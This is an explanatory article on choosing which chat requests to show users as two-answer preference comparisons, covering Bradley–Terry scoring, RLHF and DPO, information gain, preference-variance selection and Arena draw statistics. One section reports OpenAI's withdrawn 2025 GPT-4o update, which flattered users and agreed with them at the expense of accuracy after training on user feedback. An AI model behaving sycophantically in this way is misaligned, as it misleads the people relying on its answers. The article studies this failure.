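# When to ask chat users which of two answers they prefer: selecting requests for human feedback

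## How do chat products ask users to compare two answers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to write replies. Companies want those replies to suit the people who read them, but nobody has written a formula for what suits people, so companies ask them. In a preference comparison, a company shows a person two answers to the same request and records which one they choose. It can then use the choices to train a model or to decide which of two models is better. Paid workers do much of this judging, but ordinary users now do some of it too, while using the chatbot for their own tasks.

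A ChatGPT user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *ChatGPT sometimes generates duplicate responses instead of a single clear one*, that the question "When do schools finish?" had brought back two answers, "one of which was unnecessary". The post doesn't mention a request to vote, though ChatGPT's comparison screen also shows two answers at once. A made-up request for contrast is "Write a toast for my sister's wedding".

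The proposal is to ask users for a comparison only on requests like the toast. Many different toasts would work, and nobody knows better than the user whether a joke about the sister's driving will go down well. If the schools question has one right answer, two good replies will say the same thing, so the user has nothing to choose between. If the replies disagree, the user is poorly placed to pick the right one, since they asked because they didn't know the answer.

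A single-answer request has one correct answer, though it may be worded in different ways. An open-ended request has many acceptable answers, and the choice among them depends on taste, purpose or values. A gate is a rule that a product uses, before showing two answers, to decide whether to ask for a comparison.

Many requests, including both examples, mix the two types. "When do schools finish?" could mean the school day or the school year, and the answer depends on the country and often on the district. If one reply said a quarter past three and the other said the last week of June, the user's vote would give useful information about which they meant. The toast has to get the sister's name right. An explanation of the moon's phases for a ten-year-old needs fixed facts but can take many forms, and a short program has to work, though the user may also care how it reads. It seems better to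 treat the two types as ends of a scale, with the gate's cutoff somewhere along it.

### The screens

Annotators, people whom a company hires to judge answers, see the most elaborate version. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on training language models with human feedback, reproduces a screen that Anthropic used in 2022 for early work on its Claude models. The annotator converses with the model, receives two possible replies and marks a preference between them. The annotator can also write notes and rate the whole conversation. The preference scale has eight points, running from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for a tie. Lambert also describes a five-point scale that has a tie in the middle. The finer grades are mostly discarded later, and for training Anthropic kept only which reply won.

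ChatGPT shows two replies side by side under the question "Which response do you prefer?" The accompanying line varies. *Stupid Feature* quotes it as "Your choice will help make ChatGPT better", while *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* quotes "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT". *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* asks OpenAI for wider panes and a field for comments, so at least that user's screen had no place to explain a choice. All three posts are complaints, so they are a poor sample of what users see, but they do show that ChatGPT sometimes asks users to compare odd pairs. In *Stupid Feature*, the two replies were practically the same except that one began with a capital letter. Lambert also got two completions "very close in content" from an earlier version of ChatGPT, and takes this as a sign of how noisy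 this kind of data can be.

Google has a comparable feature, Inline Preference Voting, in AI Studio, its site for trying out and building with its models. According to Google's *Feedback* page, users "might occasionally see" two responses to a prompt and be asked to choose one. Google records the prompt, the conversation history, any uploaded files, both responses, the choice, and technical details such as which model wrote each response.

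The most common feedback method is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath a single reply, which rates that answer without comparing it to another. Users decide when to press it, and usually don't. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a piece of feedback, even if the user has opted out of training. The policy gives thumbs as an example but does not specify whether a side-by-side vote also counts. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* says the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years after a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

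Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, is a public website built for comparing models. According to its guide, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the site reveals which models they were only after the user votes. It draws new models for the next reply. Users need not pick a winner. The site, when it was called LMArena, told users that they might find two responses to be a tie, or find both below their standards. A vote that neither answer is better counts as a draw. People go to Arena to compare answers, unlike someone who asks a chat product when to collect a child from school and is then asked to choose between two answers.

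Image generators can collect preferences more easily than chat products. Midjourney shows several pictures for every request, and the user selects one because they want the picture. Lambert notes that companies also use these selections for training. The user gives this feedback as a by-product of the task, which would also be roughly true of a chat user choosing between two wedding toasts, but hardly true of one choosing between two statements of the same date.

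Lambert calls the interface "more of an art than a science" and says the effects of subtle changes to it are not well studied. For example, he says users can think a model is less intelligent if it replies too fast, even though they want faster answers. A draw button, a wider pane or different wording might well shift the votes, but there is little public evidence on which way or by how much.

### Training a model and comparing models

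Lambert says that companies use users' preferences either to train future models or only to compare the performance of existing ones, depending on the application. A vote on ChatGPT is therefore not necessarily used for training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a product that used feedback in both training and testing. In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in training as an additional signal of which replies to reward. It then gave the candidate model to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions, and looked at thumbs, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Within days the company withdrew it for sycophancy, because the model agreed with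 people and flattered them at the expense of accuracy. The feedback from testing had not revealed this problem. OpenAI explained that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and that using it in training had probably made the model more sycophantic.

Arena uses votes mainly to compare models. The votes produce public leaderboards, which count only votes cast while the models are anonymous, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena's *How It Works* says that the site also shares some feedback with developers to help them build better models. Google's statement of purpose for AI Studio is broad enough to cover both uses, since it includes improving products and developing machine learning technologies.

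The proposal has to account for both training and evaluation. A company that wants training data can reasonably look for the requests where a vote would be most informative. But if it wants to know whether a new model does better across all requests, it has reason to sample from all of them, including those about school timetables.

### How a vote becomes training

Suppose the user has read two toasts and picked the first. The usual way to turn that into something a computer can learn from is the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how choices relate to quality. It gives each answer a score and says that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If toast A has score a and toast B has score b, then

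P(user prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is about 2.718. Say A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then b − a is −1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that the user prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. (These scores are made up to show the arithmetic.) With equal scores the chance is 50%. With a gap of three points it is about 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give 73% again, because only the gap matters.

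The scores aren't known in advance, so the second step is to train a reward model, which reads a request and an answer and outputs a score as close as possible to what people's choices imply. It is usually a language model altered to output a number instead of text. For each recorded vote, the training program computes the chance that the formula gave to the person's choice, then adjusts the reward model to make that chance higher. The less likely the choice was, the larger the adjustment. In the example, a vote for toast A had a 73% chance, so it pushes on the gap between the scores in proportion to the remaining 27%, while a vote for B would push in proportion to 73%. After many thousands of votes, the reward model can score toasts that no person has compared.

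In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI trained the original ChatGPT this way, with a reward model built from rankings of two or more responses. By 2025 the company was combining many signals, which it says include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. Some signals can be collected without anyone voting. For example, a verifiable reward comes from an automatic check against a known answer or a test.

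Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen earlier copy of the model as a reference.

Arena uses the same formula but scores each model instead of each answer, and it ranks the models using votes across all requests. The basic formula allows only two outcomes, A or B, so anyone who collects draws has to discard them, split them between A and B, or extend the formula.

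The formula does not account for whether either answer is true. If both replies to the schools question give the wrong date, one of them still wins, perhaps because it is shorter. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. He thinks models can still learn from pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, provided that the labels are good. The proposal depends largely on whether casual users can label such pairs well.

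### What companies have disclosed about when pairs appear

Companies have disclosed very little about when their chat products ask users to compare two answers. Google says only that it happens "occasionally". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, in the entries from September 2023 to 30 October 2026, record changes as small as a new keyboard behaviour on Android but never state when ChatGPT shows two answers. The help centre's index of articles, OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, lists titles on flashcards and Apple CarPlay but none on paired responses. As of early December 2026, no laboratory is known to have publicly described using the type of request to decide when to ask for a comparison. For OpenAI and Google AI Studio, this conclusion is based on their current documentation; the help pages for Grok, Copilot, Meta AI and the Gemini app might contain more.

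This silence is weak evidence about what the companies do internally, since a laboratory could well be filtering requests already and see no reason to announce it. Users have reported near-identical pairs, which suggests that any such filter was letting some poor comparisons through. But most of those reports are undated, and people rarely write to a forum about a comparison that made sense.

Products do sort requests for other purposes. On 22 April 2026 OpenAI introduced Fast answers, which gives a quicker reply when a question doesn't need a personalised response and ChatGPT has "a high-confidence answer ready". One of its examples is a question with a single answer, which football team has won the most Super Bowls. OpenAI does not mention using the same sorting to decide when to ask users to compare answers. An earlier feature determined whether ChatGPT should think longer about a request.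 OpenAI said that this decision drew on the prompt, people's preferences and how often the model's answers were correct. The company retired the automatic switch for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026.

The closest published match to the proposal is NVIDIA's guidance on Arena, a feature of a developer tool in which annotators compare outputs from two models whose identities are hidden. NVIDIA recommends Arena when there is no ground truth to score against. Developers who have ground truth, and a metric that measures it, should "reach for something else". Even where NVIDIA recommends Arena, annotators can declare a tie, mark both outputs as bad or skip the pair. Developers decide whether to use Arena once, when setting up an evaluation, whereas a gate in a chat product would have to make that decision for every request, before the user sees a second answer.

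## How much can one comparison teach a model?

A vote is informative only if its outcome depends on something the company does not yet know, so the votes that are hardest to predict do not always teach it the most. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a vote is hardest to predict when the two answers have equal scores, because each then has a 50% chance of winning. The chances are also 50% when a user sees the same answer twice, but the company learns nothing from which copy the user picks.

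### Information gain

Information theory measures unpredictability as entropy, in units called bits. If a user has chance p of choosing answer A, the entropy of the vote is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.72 bits when p is 0.8, and 0 when the result is certain. Part of the unpredictability exists because the company doesn't know the person's taste, and a vote can reduce that part. The rest would remain even if the company knew the taste perfectly, because people are sometimes inconsistent, inattentive or indifferent. The information gain is what is left after subtracting it:

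information gain = entropy of the vote − expected entropy of the vote given the person's taste

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) used this formula for active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. It is hard to calculate directly how much a label should reduce uncertainty about all of a model's parameters, so Houlsby and colleagues rearranged the calculation to need only the chances of each possible label. They applied it to both classification and preference comparisons. Some older methods leave out the subtraction and look for the least predictable label. Houlsby and colleagues point out that these methods can repeatedly choose examples whose labels are just noisy.

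Suppose half of users want a funny wedding toast, half want a solemn one, and the company doesn't know which a given user wants. Toast A is funny and toast B is solemn. Users who want a funny toast choose A with probability 0.8, and those who want a solemn one choose A with probability 0.2. Overall, the probability of a vote for A is 0.5, so the vote's entropy is 1 bit. If the company knew the user's taste, the entropy would be 0.72 bits, so the vote provides about 0.28 bits of information about that taste.

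Measuring how much the vote reduces the company's uncertainty about the user's taste gives the same figure. Before the vote, that uncertainty is 1 bit. After a vote for A, there is an 80% chance that the user likes jokes, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, a reduction of 0.28 bits. A second vote for A on a similar pair would raise that chance to about 94%.

If the two toasts were equivalent, both kinds of user would choose A with a chance of 0.5. The entropy of the vote would still be 1 bit, but knowing the user's taste would not reduce it, so the vote would provide no information about that taste. If instead every joke-lover chose A and everyone else chose B, the vote would provide a full bit, the most that any choice between two answers can provide.

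Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, tried the formula on people who were teaching robots how to move. An established method, volume removal, selects the questions expected to rule out the most possible preferences. To learn how fast someone wants a robot to reach for a plate, between 0 and 10 metres per second, it might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. That question divides the range in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart. The paper proves that two identical options get the best possible score under volume removal and the worst under information gain.

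Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people for two simulated tasks and 12 for one task on a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order and without knowing which method each question came from. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The study was small and tested movements rather than text, but it suggests that questions people can answer easily need not be less useful for learning.

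### Three causes of a useless vote

A vote may teach the model nothing because the answers are equivalent, the user chose at random, or the company could already predict the result. The table compares these cases with the two toasts. All its numbers are made up, and the two tastes are equally common in each row.

| Case | Chance of choosing A, taste 1 | Chance of choosing A, taste 2 | Entropy of the vote (bits) | Expected entropy given taste (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
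|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes differ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Equivalent answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Tastes differ, but half of users choose at random | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Nearly everyone prefers A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

Random choices remove more information than their share of the votes. If half of users choose at random and the other half vote sincerely, about three quarters of the information is lost, because the company can't tell which votes to trust. A draw button might help, since an "About Equal" option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers in the robot simulations.

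Someone who asks when school ends and sees two different dates may also choose at random, however carefully they read, or pick the answer that is shorter or sounds more confident. Such a vote can provide information about style but none about the date. Houlsby and colleagues account for this by separating the parameters of interest from the rest and counting only information about the former. Ordinary training on votes doesn't separate them, so it raises the score of the whole winning answer, including the date.

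If one toast gets the sister's name wrong, the vote is predictable. Nearly every user will reject that toast, whatever their sense of humour, so the company learns almost nothing about taste. A vote can also become predictable as the company learns what a user likes. Once it is 99% sure that a user likes jokes, a vote between the funny toast and the solemn one yields only about 0.01 bits, compared with 0.28 when it had no idea.

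Useless votes still change the model, because training adjusts the gap between the two scores after every vote. If the answers are equivalent and their scores are equal, each vote pushes the gap towards the winning answer with half the maximum strength. These pushes cancel over many votes but add noise over a few. Predictable votes cancel too. If the reward model gives toast A a 73% chance of winning and 73% of users choose it, the many small pushes towards A balance the fewer, larger pushes towards B. In general, the average push is proportional to q − p, where q is the share of users who choose A and p is the share the model predicts, so the model learns from votes, on average, only where its predictions are wrong.

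### Preference variance

Calculating information gain requires a list of possible tastes and a probability for each, which is hard to maintain for a large language model. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, proposed a simpler measure. Take one request, let the model write two answers independently, and calculate the chance that the first would beat the second. Preference variance is how much that chance varies from one pair of answers to another:

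preference variance = Var[P(first answer beats second)]

The average chance must be 0.5, since either answer could have come first. Preference variance therefore measures how far the predicted preferences are from an even split. It ranges from 0, when every pair is evenly split, to at most 0.25.

Guo and colleagues illustrate low variance with "Are you an AI assistant?", which a model answers in much the same way each time. Their example of high variance is "How to hack a computer?", where some answers may comply and others refuse.

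To estimate the variance, they had a model write five answers to each request and scored them with an existing reward model. They used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference between each pair of scores into a predicted probability of preferring the first answer, then averaged the squared distance of these probabilities from 0.5 over all 20 ordered pairs. This requires no votes, so a company could in principle do it before deciding whether to ask a user.

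With only two answers the arithmetic is short. If their scores differ by 0.1, the predicted preference is about 0.525, and the estimated variance is 0.025², or roughly 0.0006. If their scores differ by 2, the predicted preference is about 0.88 and the variance is 0.38², or roughly 0.145. (The scores are again invented.)

The paper's main theorem connects this variance to DPO. At each step, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to make to the model's parameters. For any request,

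size of the DPO gradient ≤ C × (preference variance)^(1/3)

C is 8 times the product of DPO's setting for the strength of the preference signal, the maximum length of an answer, and a limit on how sharply the model's outputs respond to its parameters. In the example, the variances differ by a factor of about 230, and the cube root of 230 is about 6. So if C is the same for both requests, the limit on the gradient is about six times higher for the request with the wider gap.

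The proof sorts pairs of answers by whether the predicted preference lies within some distance c of 0.5. For pairs inside that band, the pushes in opposite directions nearly cancel, so together they contribute at most a constant times c. Pairs outside the band may have large gradients, but there can't be many of them if the variance is low. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result on how often a quantity can stray far from its average, limits their share to the variance divided by c². The total is therefore at most a constant times

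c + (preference variance)/c²

Widening the band increases the first term and decreases the second. The best compromise is to set c to the cube root of twice the variance, which is where the cube root in the theorem comes from.

Since this is an upper bound, the average gradient must be small when the variance is low, but it can also be small when the variance is high. A large gradient isn't always useful either, because it might push the model towards a confident mistake.

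A more serious limitation is that the proof draws the winning and losing answers independently from the model, so each answer is equally likely to win, whatever users prefer. Suppose the model gives each answer in every pair a 50% chance of winning, so the preference variance is zero, but users consistently choose the funnier answer. The average push depends on the difference between what users choose and what the model predicts. That difference is large here, so the model can learn a lot from the request, even though the theorem appears to imply that it would learn little.

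The paper's second theorem covers variance estimated with a separate reward model before training starts. It adds error terms to the variance, including twice the reward model's largest error on any possible answer. Variance can't exceed 0.25, so an error of 0.125 on a single answer is enough to make the limit as loose for a request with no variance as for one with the maximum. It must be very hard to guarantee smaller errors than that on every possible answer, so the case for preference variance depends mostly on experiments.

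### Earlier work on reward variance

Guo and colleagues adapted their argument from research on RLHF. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved that the gradient for a request is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards to the power 2/3, which is again the cube root of the variance. So if all the answers a model is likely to give get similar scores, reinforcement learning can hardly improve them, even if they are all poor.

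They found the problem in practice with GPT-2 and T5-base, two small older models. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many inputs had rewards that were poor on average and barely varied. Reinforcement learning did little for those inputs. Training first on examples of good answers was the most promising remedy, and on some datasets examples for 1% of the inputs gave 96% of the benefit of using them all.

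A model can still have something to learn about a request with one right answer when its answers don't vary. For example, it may give the same wrong date for the end of term every time. Comparing two of those answers won't teach it the right date, so someone has to supply it.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better language model. Even a reward model that ranks every answer correctly can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives nearly the same score to the answers the language model is likely to produce.

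To test this, they used one reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five others to imitate it, and made a seventh that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but with the scores squeezed together. They then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with each of the seven. After one pass through the data, the correlation between reward variance and improvement, as ArmoRM measured it, was 0.83. For accuracy on the language model's own answers, the correlation was −0.28. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Seven reward models are too few for the exact figures to mean much, and the squeezed one lowers the correlation for accuracy by design. Still, the language model improved more slowly with the squeezed reward model than with less accurate ones.

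The same paper shows why high variance isn't enough. In another test, using publicly available reward models, the one that produced the most variance was also inaccurate. Language models trained with it improved the most on its own scores, but they didn't improve more on the measure the researchers used to represent human judgement. If chat users can't tell which of two dates is right, a reward model trained on their votes could also give answers widely separated scores that don't reflect correctness.

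### What happened when researchers selected by preference variance

Guo and colleagues trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, on requests from UltraFeedback (about 60,000 requests) and from a set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. For each model and collection, they trained separately on the half of the requests with the highest preference variance, the half with the lowest, and a random half. A reward model chose the best and worst of the generated answers as the winner and loser, so the experiment used no human votes.

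They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of wins, corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

| Model | Training requests | Highest-variance half | Random half | Lowest-variance half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
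| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest-variance half's advantage over a random half ranges from 0.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The paper reports standard errors of 1 to 2 points, so several of these differences could be chance. Their direction is more persuasive than their size, because the highest-variance half scored higher in eleven of twelve comparisons and tied in the other. Those twelve include uncorrected win rates and results on a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard, and they aren't independent.

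The paper claims that training on a tenth of the data can work better than training on all of it. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on the 10% of UltraFeedback requests with the highest variance, this time using the dataset's own labels. Without a correction for length, the model's final win rate on AlpacaEval was 37.0%, compared with 36.4% for a model trained on all the requests and 24.2% before any of this training. The 0.6-point gap between the two trained models is well within the margin of error. With the correction, their win rates were 34.3% and 32.5%, which is slightly more convincing.

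The safer conclusion is that a tenth of the data did about as well as all of it. That would still be a large saving, but the experiment doesn't show that preference variance was responsible, because no model was trained on a random tenth. The other 90% of the labels might have been nearly redundant however the researchers chose the tenth.

Guo and colleagues also mistakenly describe UltraFeedback's labels as human annotations. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), who built the dataset, report in *UltraFeedback* that GPT-4 scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Their table of datasets lists UltraFeedback's annotator as "AI". The 10% result therefore concerns how many of GPT-4's judgements are needed to train a model. Votes from people with a task to finish are likely to be noisier, and might need more repetition.

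### Variance is not the same as request type

The paper's results on WebGPT suggest that preference variance isn't always high for open-ended requests and low for single-answer ones, which makes the proposal harder to carry out. WebGPT is a collection of about 20,000 question-and-answer pairs that depend heavily on facts from the web. The half with the highest variance gave better results than the half with the lowest, regardless of which of three reward models was used to measure variance. With the largest reward model, the length-corrected win rate was 35.4% for the high-variance half and 33.7% for the low-variance half. High-variance requests also gave better results than requests with the widest gap between their best and worst scores, another common way to select requests.

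So some factual questions produce answers that differ in ways a reward model can detect. One answer may be wrong, omit half of the explanation, or make the main point hard to find. A gate that excluded every factual question would discard these comparisons. However, the test relied on a reward model instead of users, and it measured general helpfulness rather than factual accuracy.

For open-ended requests the mismatch may be worse. Half of users prefer the funny toast and half the solemn one, so a reward model trained on everyone's votes will give the two toasts about the same score. The estimated preference variance of that pair is then close to zero, even though a vote would yield 0.28 bits about the user's taste. A gate based on preference variance could turn away exactly the kind of request that the proposal is meant to keep. (The information is only worth having if the company can use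 it, for instance to adapt later replies to that user. A model with one score for everybody would average it away.)

The reverse can happen with the hacking question. A reward model may score a refusal far above a set of instructions. The preference variance is then high, but the reward model can already predict the user's vote, so asking for it would add little. The comparison can still be useful for training, because DPO teaches the language model the reward model's preference. This suggests that preference variance is better for choosing which requests to train on than for choosing which to show to a person.

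### Other ways to choose comparisons

Developers already discard pairs of answers that are too close in quality. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes using another language model to score several answers to each request and pairing the best with the worst. For helpfulness, the developers kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and the worst scored at least 2 points lower. This removes near-ties and pairs in which both answers are poor.

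Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They rank labelled comparisons by how much higher an already trained model scores the winner than the loser, and keep those with the smallest gaps. Across four datasets, one with human labels and three synthetic, training on the selected 10% beat training on the full data in more than 67.5% of cases. They reason that a comparison with a small gap changes the model more in training, and that a comparison is most informative when the model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning, because entropy is highest there.

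The argument about entropy leaves out the subtraction in the formula for information gain, so it would apply equally to two copies of the same answer. The rule also treats the gap as negative when the losing answer has the higher score, which puts those pairs at the top of the list. If the labels are good, these pairs are the model's mistakes and well worth studying, but among votes from casual users, many would be slips and random taps. And because the rule depends on which answer won, developers can't use it to decide whether to ask for a vote.

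A standard result for the Bradley–Terry model helps to explain how both approaches could work. The information that a vote carries about a parameter of the model is

p(1 − p) × g²

where p is the predicted chance that A wins and g is how much the gap between the two scores changes when the parameter changes. The first part is largest at p = 0.5, which favours evenly matched answers. But for identical answers g is zero, because no change to the parameters can separate them. The best comparison is between answers that differ a great deal and are still hard to call, like a funny toast and a touching one. A rule that looks only at scores can't distinguish that pair from two copies of the same toast.

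In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) apply this reasoning to a whole set of comparisons at once. They assume that generating answers is cheap and human labels are expensive, so they generate many answers to each request and choose which pairs people should judge. They show that the choice of pairs affects DPO through a single information matrix, a table of how much the comparisons reveal about each direction in which the model could change. They give matching upper and lower limits on how far the trained model falls short of the best one, whereas Guo and colleagues have only an upper limit on the gradient. In experiments with film reviews and Anthropic's public comparisons, their method needed fewer labels than common alternatives. The method also accounts for repetition, since the hundredth comparison of jokes in toasts adds less information than the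 first.

Selection doesn't always help, though. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with an active-learning method that first selects the requests on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the widest score gap. The study trained four models of up to about 7 billion parameters and used several reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Active selection had no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. However, it helped one weaker model, Gemma-2B, avoid occasional collapses in its general abilities.

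Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, on two curated datasets, with AI judges. A chat product probably receives many more trivial requests than a curated dataset contains, so even a crude filter might have more to remove there. Still, their result sets a reasonable standard for any gate, which is that it should beat asking about the same number of requests at random.

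## What do recorded votes show about easy and factual requests?

If single-answer requests tend to produce equivalent answers, they should end in draws more often than other requests. Arena's votes can be used to check this, because users can record a draw and the site has released many of the votes. No chat product is known to have released comparable records.

### Draws on easy and objective requests

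In an October 2025 study, researchers examined three sets of Arena votes, containing about 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 comparisons. Roughly 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good, as chess ratings do for two players. The researchers suspected that draws more often result from the request, because two models of very different ability can both answer an easy question well.

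GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, rated 3,000 of the requests for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest requests and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the ratings of the two competing models did little to predict draws. These results fit the idea behind the gate, but only requests at the extremes of the scales clearly differed from the rest. The results therefore give little support to a rule that sorts the many requests in between, such as a request to explain the moon's phases to a ten-year-old.

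Another weakness is that GPT-4.1 may label a request easy because it is easy for models, and may label questions as objective differently than a user would. The two categories also overlap, since "What is the capital of France?" is both easy and objective, so multiplying their ratios would be wrong.

Even with a risk ratio of 1.35, voters could still pick a winner about half the time on highly objective requests. If a hypothetical 35% of votes on ordinary requests were draws, about 47% of votes on highly objective requests would be. Voters also sometimes pick an incorrect answer. In votes that Arena released in July 2023, someone asked who the last monarch of the UK was, then chose an answer that ended Elizabeth II's reign in 2020, two years too early.

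Arena users also differ from ordinary chat users, since many presumably write requests to test the models. It isn't clear how this affects the draw rate. Ordinary users may have less patience for finding small differences and so declare more draws. But if the screen has no draw button, people with no preference have to skip the question or pick an answer. An engineer wrote in 2024 that friends who had used such comparisons in products said most users voted at random without reading both answers. This is hearsay, but if the 47% who would have declared a draw chose at random instead, most of the information would be lost, as in the toast example.

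### Do draws help to rate models?

The same study tested its explanation by changing how draws affect ratings. Elo, a system originally designed for chess, updates a model's rating after each comparison:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. K controls how far one vote can move the rating. The expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings:

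expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

A model rated 1100 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1000. If they draw and K is 10, the stronger model loses 1.4 points and the weaker one gains 1.4. This change makes sense if the draw is evidence that the models are closer in ability than their ratings suggested, but less sense if the user only typed "hello" and both models returned the greeting.

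The researchers left the ratings unchanged after every draw, then used them to predict later votes, including draws. Across four rating systems, accuracy improved by 1% to 3% in relative terms; a 3% improvement would raise an accuracy of 50% to 51.5%. Dropping votes at random did not bring the same benefit, so the improvement didn't come simply from making fewer updates.

Even a small gain is surprising, because the researchers ignored about a third of the votes. If draws were good evidence that two models were equally capable, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse. But the experiment concerns ratings of whole models, so it doesn't show that draws are useless for training a reward model. A reward model could learn from a draw that two particular answers deserve similar scores.

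Draws can also be useful if a rating system handles them separately. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) added a few parameters to the Bradley–Terry model for how often related models draw and how decisively one beats the other. On 1.8 million Arena votes, nearly all of the improvement in predicting results came from the parameters for draws. So draws follow patterns that a company could learn, even if they give little information about which model is better.

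### Two kinds of draw

Arena offers two buttons for a draw, "tie" and "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, counted 18.7% ties and 17.0% "both are bad" among about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Nearly half of the draws came from people who were unhappy with both answers. Those votes aren't evidence that the answers were equivalent, since two answers can be bad in different ways.

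Easy requests seem to produce fewer "both are bad" votes. Chen and colleagues looked separately at single-message English requests that an automatic labeller had not marked as complex, as problem-solving, or as involving code or maths. "Both are bad" made up 14.7% of votes on these requests, compared with 17.1% of all votes on the same set of models. The share was 11.1% for requests that many people had sent.

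If easy requests produce more draws overall but fewer "both are bad" votes, the extra draws must be ordinary ties. As a rough illustration, multiplying a 35% draw rate by 1.37 gives 48% for easy requests. Subtracting the 14.7% that are "both are bad" votes leaves about 33% for ties, compared with 19% across all requests. The two studies define easy requests differently, so the exact figures mean little, but the higher share of ties supports the proposal.

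Chen and colleagues also found that voters became harder to please. They restricted this analysis to models that had not changed, such as dated versions that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to keep fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties barely moved. The increase remained when the researchers followed the same voters over time and when they accounted for measured changes in requests and in Arena's interface.

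For this reason, a company shouldn't treat a draw rate from 2024 as fixed. Models have also improved a great deal since then, so two current models probably agree on more factual questions than two models from 2023 did. That would make ties on those questions more common, but none of these studies measured this.

### Similar models and similar answers

Chat products may also see more draws than Arena because they are more likely to compare two versions of their own model, or two answers from a single model, while Arena usually pairs models from different companies. Bakshi and colleagues found that 44% of votes between versions of the same model were draws, as were 43% of votes between different sizes of a model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. The draw rate for two versions of one model was therefore about 1.26 times the rate for unrelated models, not far below the factor of 1.35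 for highly objective requests.

Similar wording probably explains part of this. Pairs of models whose answers were worded more alike drew more often, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.43. The higher draw rate for related models also mostly held when Bakshi and colleagues compared pairs with similar gaps in their ratings. Ratings may have predicted so little in the 2025 study because two models with the same rating can still write very different answers to the same request.

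Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found a stronger link between closeness and ties. Lee measured closeness by how evenly two models split their direct comparisons. The correlation between a pair's winning margin and its tie rate was −0.575, and the median tie rate was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% for close pairs. The results probably differ partly because averaging a pair's votes removes most of the variation between requests. Closeness can then predict a pair's average tie rate fairly well but help little in predicting whether the next vote will be a tie.

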